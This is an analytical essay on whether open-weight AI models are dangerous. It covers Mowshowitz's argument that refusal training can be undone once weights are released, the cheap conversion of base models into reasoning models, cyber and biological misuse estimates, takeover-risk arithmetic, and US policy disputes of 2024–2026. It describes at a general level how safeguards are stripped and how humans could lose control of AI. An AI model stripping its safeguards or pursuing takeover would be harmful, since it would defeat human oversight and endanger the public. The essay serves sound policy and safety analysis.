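Nobody can recall a model's files once they are released, and Mowshowitz argues that its safeguards do not survive release. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but no known method stops people who have the files from undoing that training. He concludes that a developer deciding whether to publish a model should assume that a version without refusals will be available to everybody, including terrorists, people planning cyberattacks, and the occasional person who would tell an AI to take over the world as a joke.

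The released model can also become more capable, because turning a base model into a reasoning model is cheap. Mowshowitz accepted Claude's guess that the step from V3 to R1 took $2–3 million in computing, and thought the same step might cost $4–6 million, or perhaps double that, for a model like Claude Sonnet. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 much lower, at $294,000 for about 147,000 hours of processor time at $2 an hour, in the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025.

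So the estimate was seven to ten times too high, which strengthens Mowshowitz's argument. The lower figure covers only computing, and a team without DeepSeek's engineers and practice problems would have to spend more. But many organizations could afford ten times as much. A safety test of a base model is of little use if it ignores what they could add to the model.

Mowshowitz saw only two defences of open weights. One was that models were still too weak to do the worst things. The other was the "good guy with an AI" theory, that defenders with better models or more computing power will protect everyone else. That theory requires the defenders to stay ahead indefinitely, and it fails if attacking is much easier than defending.

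He argues that humans could lose control without anyone intending it. Suppose strong AI is everywhere and nobody can limit its use. A company that lets AI make more of its decisions will tend to beat one that waits for human approval, so its competitors have to do the same. Eventually humans have little control over anything important. Closed models create the same pressure, but a government could at least regulate the few companies that run them. Writing about Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model, in *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) made the related point that most AI policy assumes a small number of providers who can filter requests and check who their customers are. Clark works for Anthropic, one of those providers, but most AI policy does make this assumption.

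### Teortaxes on misuse and on loss of control

A search found no reply by Teortaxes to the argument that released models will help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks.

On loss of control, Teortaxes and Zack Davis discussed training models in pairs. Teortaxes expected that rewarding both copies for being "very nice" would mostly be enough, then conceded that it might be harder. Mowshowitz said he would try training in pairs if he couldn't think of anything better, but that it wouldn't be sufficient.

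Even if it were sufficient, it wouldn't answer the objection to releasing weights. If DeepSeek publishes a thoroughly nice model, anyone who downloads it can change the weights that make it nice. Teortaxes' answer covers only the model as DeepSeek releases it. To cover altered copies, it would need a further claim, perhaps that the unaltered copies could restrain the altered ones, which is the "good guy with an AI" theory again.

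Teortaxes didn't think these systems were well understood, either. In another post from those weeks, Teortaxes called R1 "very alien" and a "pretty confused" mind, and hoped that training with several copies would give it an "ego boundary", because it kept confusing itself with the user.

Teortaxes' case for release also doesn't rely on AI staying weak. In January 2025 Teortaxes thought that DeepSeek had "cracked the code" and mainly needed a far larger cluster of computers. A February 2026 post on human unemployability also suggests that Teortaxes expects very powerful AI. This makes the missing reply on misuse more important, because someone who expects AI to replace most workers can hardly argue, as someone who expects a plateau could, that open models will never be much help to a terrorist.

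### How dangerous were open models by 2026?

The clearest evidence is about cyberattacks, and most of it concerns what models can do. By August 2026, according to an Astral Codex Ten essay, AI had become very good at hacking, perhaps better than any human, and the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If criminals use these models, the damage will probably run to billions of dollars, according to the essay.

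It is harder to say how much of that damage would be marginal risk. The essay notes that hackers already attack hundreds of people every day. Without open models, some of them would get similar help from closed ones. Others might find closed models too expensive, or lose access when a provider shut down their accounts.

Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* (July 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, on how far open models trail closed ones. On narrow cyber tasks the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten months the year before. In one longer exercise, a simulated network attack, the open model GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released less than seven months earlier. The gap is roughly how long defenders can use a new ability before anyone can download a model that has it.

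Mowshowitz didn't think K3 itself would be a disaster. He put the chance that people would regret allowing its release at about 10%, and the chance that it was a rather serious mistake at about 2%. Early users reported no safeguards against misuse, but one who tested its security skills found those skills disappointing. Mowshowitz was more uneasy about biology. K3 beat Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 on a test of judgment in computational biology, and nobody was routinely testing open models for biological risk. He also expected an open model to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of the year unless the Chinese government intervened. According to Thinking Machines Lab, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, in every major operating system and browser.

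A risk that sounds tolerable for one release adds up over many. If each of ten releases had an independent 2% risk of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one would be 18%. Later models will presumably be more dangerous than K3.

Marginal-risk assessments can miss this accumulation. Before publishing its Inkling models, Thinking Machines Lab tested them for a broad range of harms, gave four outside organizations early access, and trained a version to find out the worst it could do. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. That method is sensible for judging one model, but if every developer compares its model with the last one released, the total risk can grow a great deal even if no single release adds a material amount.

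### Where the figure of 100,000 deaths comes from

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, was written soon after Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that its Opus 4 model would significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic was mainly worried about biological weapons. The essay estimates that open-weight models that can give such help would cause perhaps 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if such models were closed and well safeguarded.

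Most of this comes from a small chance of a pandemic. The author puts COVID's death toll at 30 million and thinks open models would raise the yearly chance of something similar by somewhat more than 0.1%:

$$0.001 \times 30{,}000{,}000 = 30{,}000$$

COVID-sized pandemics alone would account for 100,000 deaths only if the added chance of one were about 0.33%. Deadlier pandemics or a wave of imitators after one well-publicized attack could explain the difference, and the author mentions both. So the figure is a guess at the order of magnitude. It also doesn't describe a typical year, since in most years nobody would die and very occasionally millions would.

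The largest unknown is how many people both want to do this and are at least slightly competent. One commenter pointed out that terrorists already have cheap ways to do enormous damage and seldom use them. Another thought 0.1% was too low.

If a life is valued at $1–10 million, 100,000 deaths a year cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion. The author doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large, and would keep the models closed on those grounds alone.

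Accounting for the risk of losing control of AI changes the author's answer. The author puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of people, or 1.6 billion out of eight billion, counting takeover and other causes. If a year of open weights caused 100,000 deaths, it would still save lives overall if it reduced those 1.6 billion expected deaths by more than one part in 16,000. The author thinks it probably would, because outside researchers can examine and alter open models, and because the public would become more aware of what AI can do.

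By the same arithmetic, an equally small increase in takeover risk would double the harm. The author grants that open weights might also help outsiders make AI more capable, which would raise the risk. Because the calculation includes a number as large as 1.6 billion, the result depends almost entirely on whether open weights help safety research more than they help capabilities, which nobody has measured. One commenter said that safety researchers had barely used the full V3 or R1 and worked mostly with small models. The author replied that people did use the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but agreed that the benefit was uncertain. If the commenter is right, developers could publish small models, keep the largest ones closed, and lose little of the research.

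The author wouldn't campaign for releasing open weights, calling it "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. But the author also thinks people whose main concern is takeover shouldn't campaign against release, because it is probably good on balance by their own standards and a fight with the many supporters of open weights would be damaging. The author says they should instead press developers to keep their own safety promises and to filter virology out of training data, which might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. Better screening of synthetic DNA orders could remove most of the risk from models at this level of ability.

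The author expects to change sides once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or can copy and sustain themselves without help. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that Anthropic was already producing 80% of its code with its Claude Code tool. This suggests that advice written for the models of 2025 may not apply for long, although the share of code a model writes doesn't measure how much faster research goes.

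Astral Codex Ten reached a similar political conclusion for a different reason. It argued that governments rarely act before a disaster and overreact after a small one, so safety advocates should save their influence for risks that give no warning. By this argument, bioterrorism would give warning, because AI would make attacks twice as effective before making them a thousand times as effective, and the first attack that killed two people would lead to a ban.

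This seems too confident to me. A ban after the first attack would stop new releases but couldn't remove the copies people already had, so it would come too late if any model already released was good enough for a much worse attack. The essay acknowledges a related danger, that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that the small attack may never come.

### Proposals to restrict release in the United States

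California's SB 1047, in 2024, would have required developers of very large models to test them and certify that the models were unlikely to cause major harm. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reports that critics feared the added liability would discourage companies like Meta from releasing weights. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, said he supported open source. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, by an opponent of the bill, celebrates the veto.

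On 29 January 2025, amid the excitement over R1, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China. TechInformed (2025) reported that it would have prohibited Americans from downloading R1, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison and fines of up to $1 million for individuals and $100 million for companies. The bill would have been far harsher than SB 1047, and it would have restricted R1 because it came from China, regardless of what the model could do.

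The main dispute came in July 2026. PPC Land summarizes an Axios report of 20 July on several earlier attempts inside the Trump administration to limit Chinese models. The Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. The White House had considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about innovation had blocked all of these proposals, but K3 revived the idea of limiting Chinese models. Mowshowitz, who is alarmed by open weights, was still "absolutely not in favor" of a ban and called the hosting rule "deeply stupid".

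Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter, followed four days later. It had 77 signatory organizations at first and 235 by 2 August. The signatories admit that developers can't control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government for more computing power for startups and researchers, and for shared datasets and testing tools. They also ask it to avoid "premature restrictions".

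According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign. On 27 July, Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He argued that stopping American businesses from using open models would not reduce misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed keeping advanced chips from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

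Amodei also disputed the claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Software is different because a company can patch it within days of learning about a flaw. The signatories don't answer this objection in their letter, which discusses cybersecurity but never mentions biology.

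Some labs may not take part in the testing he proposes, a problem he partly admits when he says it would have to be global. Mowshowitz reports that Moonshot didn't submit K3 for the White House's voluntary 30-day review. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* says that DeepSeek appeared to have released V3.2 without any safety testing.

By August, Astral Codex Ten could find nobody who admitted to leading a campaign for a ban, and the administration had stopped short of asking for one. Amodei expects chip controls to do more than a ban, because China makes few advanced chips and, in his view, can't build models more powerful than America's without American chips. These controls might slow the next Chinese model, but they wouldn't affect weights people have already downloaded.

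A search found no response by Teortaxes to SB 1047, the Hawley bill or the July proposals. The closest is the February 2026 post about "unaligned utilitarians" steering state policy. AI safety researchers call an AI "unaligned" when its goals conflict with people's, so Teortaxes was probably turning the word against their own field. On that reading, the utilitarians are safety advocates who judge policies by adding up expected deaths, and Teortaxes objects more to their influence over governments than to any particular estimate. This is an interpretation, because the phrase alone doesn't identify anyone.

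If that is what Teortaxes meant, it doesn't fit the events of July well. The LessWrong essay makes a strongly utilitarian argument, but its author advises against campaigning. Most safety organizations stayed neutral, according to Astral Codex Ten, and the push for limits came largely from officials worried about China. An unnamed source did tell Axios that leading labs or their allies proposed a ban to the administration every few months. That would give Teortaxes' suspicion some support, though commercial interest alone could explain such lobbying.

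### Releasing weights in stages

Several proposals fall between a ban and immediate release. Thinking Machines Lab suggests that a developer first offer a model through a monitored service. The developer would then let customers fine-tune it on the developer's computers or give it to vetted defenders, and would publish the weights only when the evidence from each stage supports it. Defenders would have time to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers could download it. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) also want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, with common standards for deciding which models are safe to release.

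For cyberattacks, staged release seems clearly better than either extreme, provided the stages are quick. A few months of early access could give defenders enough time to repair a lot of software. Early access would achieve less in biology, where defences take years, so a developer might have to remove the dangerous knowledge before release or not release the model at all.

Staged release also depends on other developers doing the same. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. If a lab spends six months releasing a model in stages while a competitor publishes an equally capable one in the first week, the careful lab loses users and the public gets hardly any protection.
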